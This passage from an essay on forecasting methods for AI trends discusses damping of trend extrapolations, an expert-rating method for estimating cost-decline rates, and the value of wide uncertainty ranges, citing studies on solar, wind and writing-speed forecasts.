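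Damping would have made the solar forecasts worse because they were already too cautious, but solar had several decades of data. Armstrong and colleagues advise particular caution when a forecast covers a longer period than the data, as most long-range AI forecasts do. That caution reduced the error by 43% in the one comparison they found. For trends that conflict with what is known about their causes, caution reduced the error by an average of 30% across ten comparisons.

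### Asking experts a different question and widening the range

Experts may be more useful for judging causes than for predicting prices. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each unit needs customising. Researchers then use the records of similar technologies to convert the ratings into a rate of cost decline. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. The equivalent for AI would be to ask engineers whether a saving can happen again, then calculate the price rather than ask them for it.

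Forecasts still need a wide range after all of these adjustments. Widening the range doesn't make the central forecast more accurate, but it does make the stated odds more accurate. Meng and her co-authors found that experts' ranges are generally narrower than statistical ones. Steinhardt's 2023 forecast of writing speed, whose middle half covered a 42-fold range, is a good example of a wide range.
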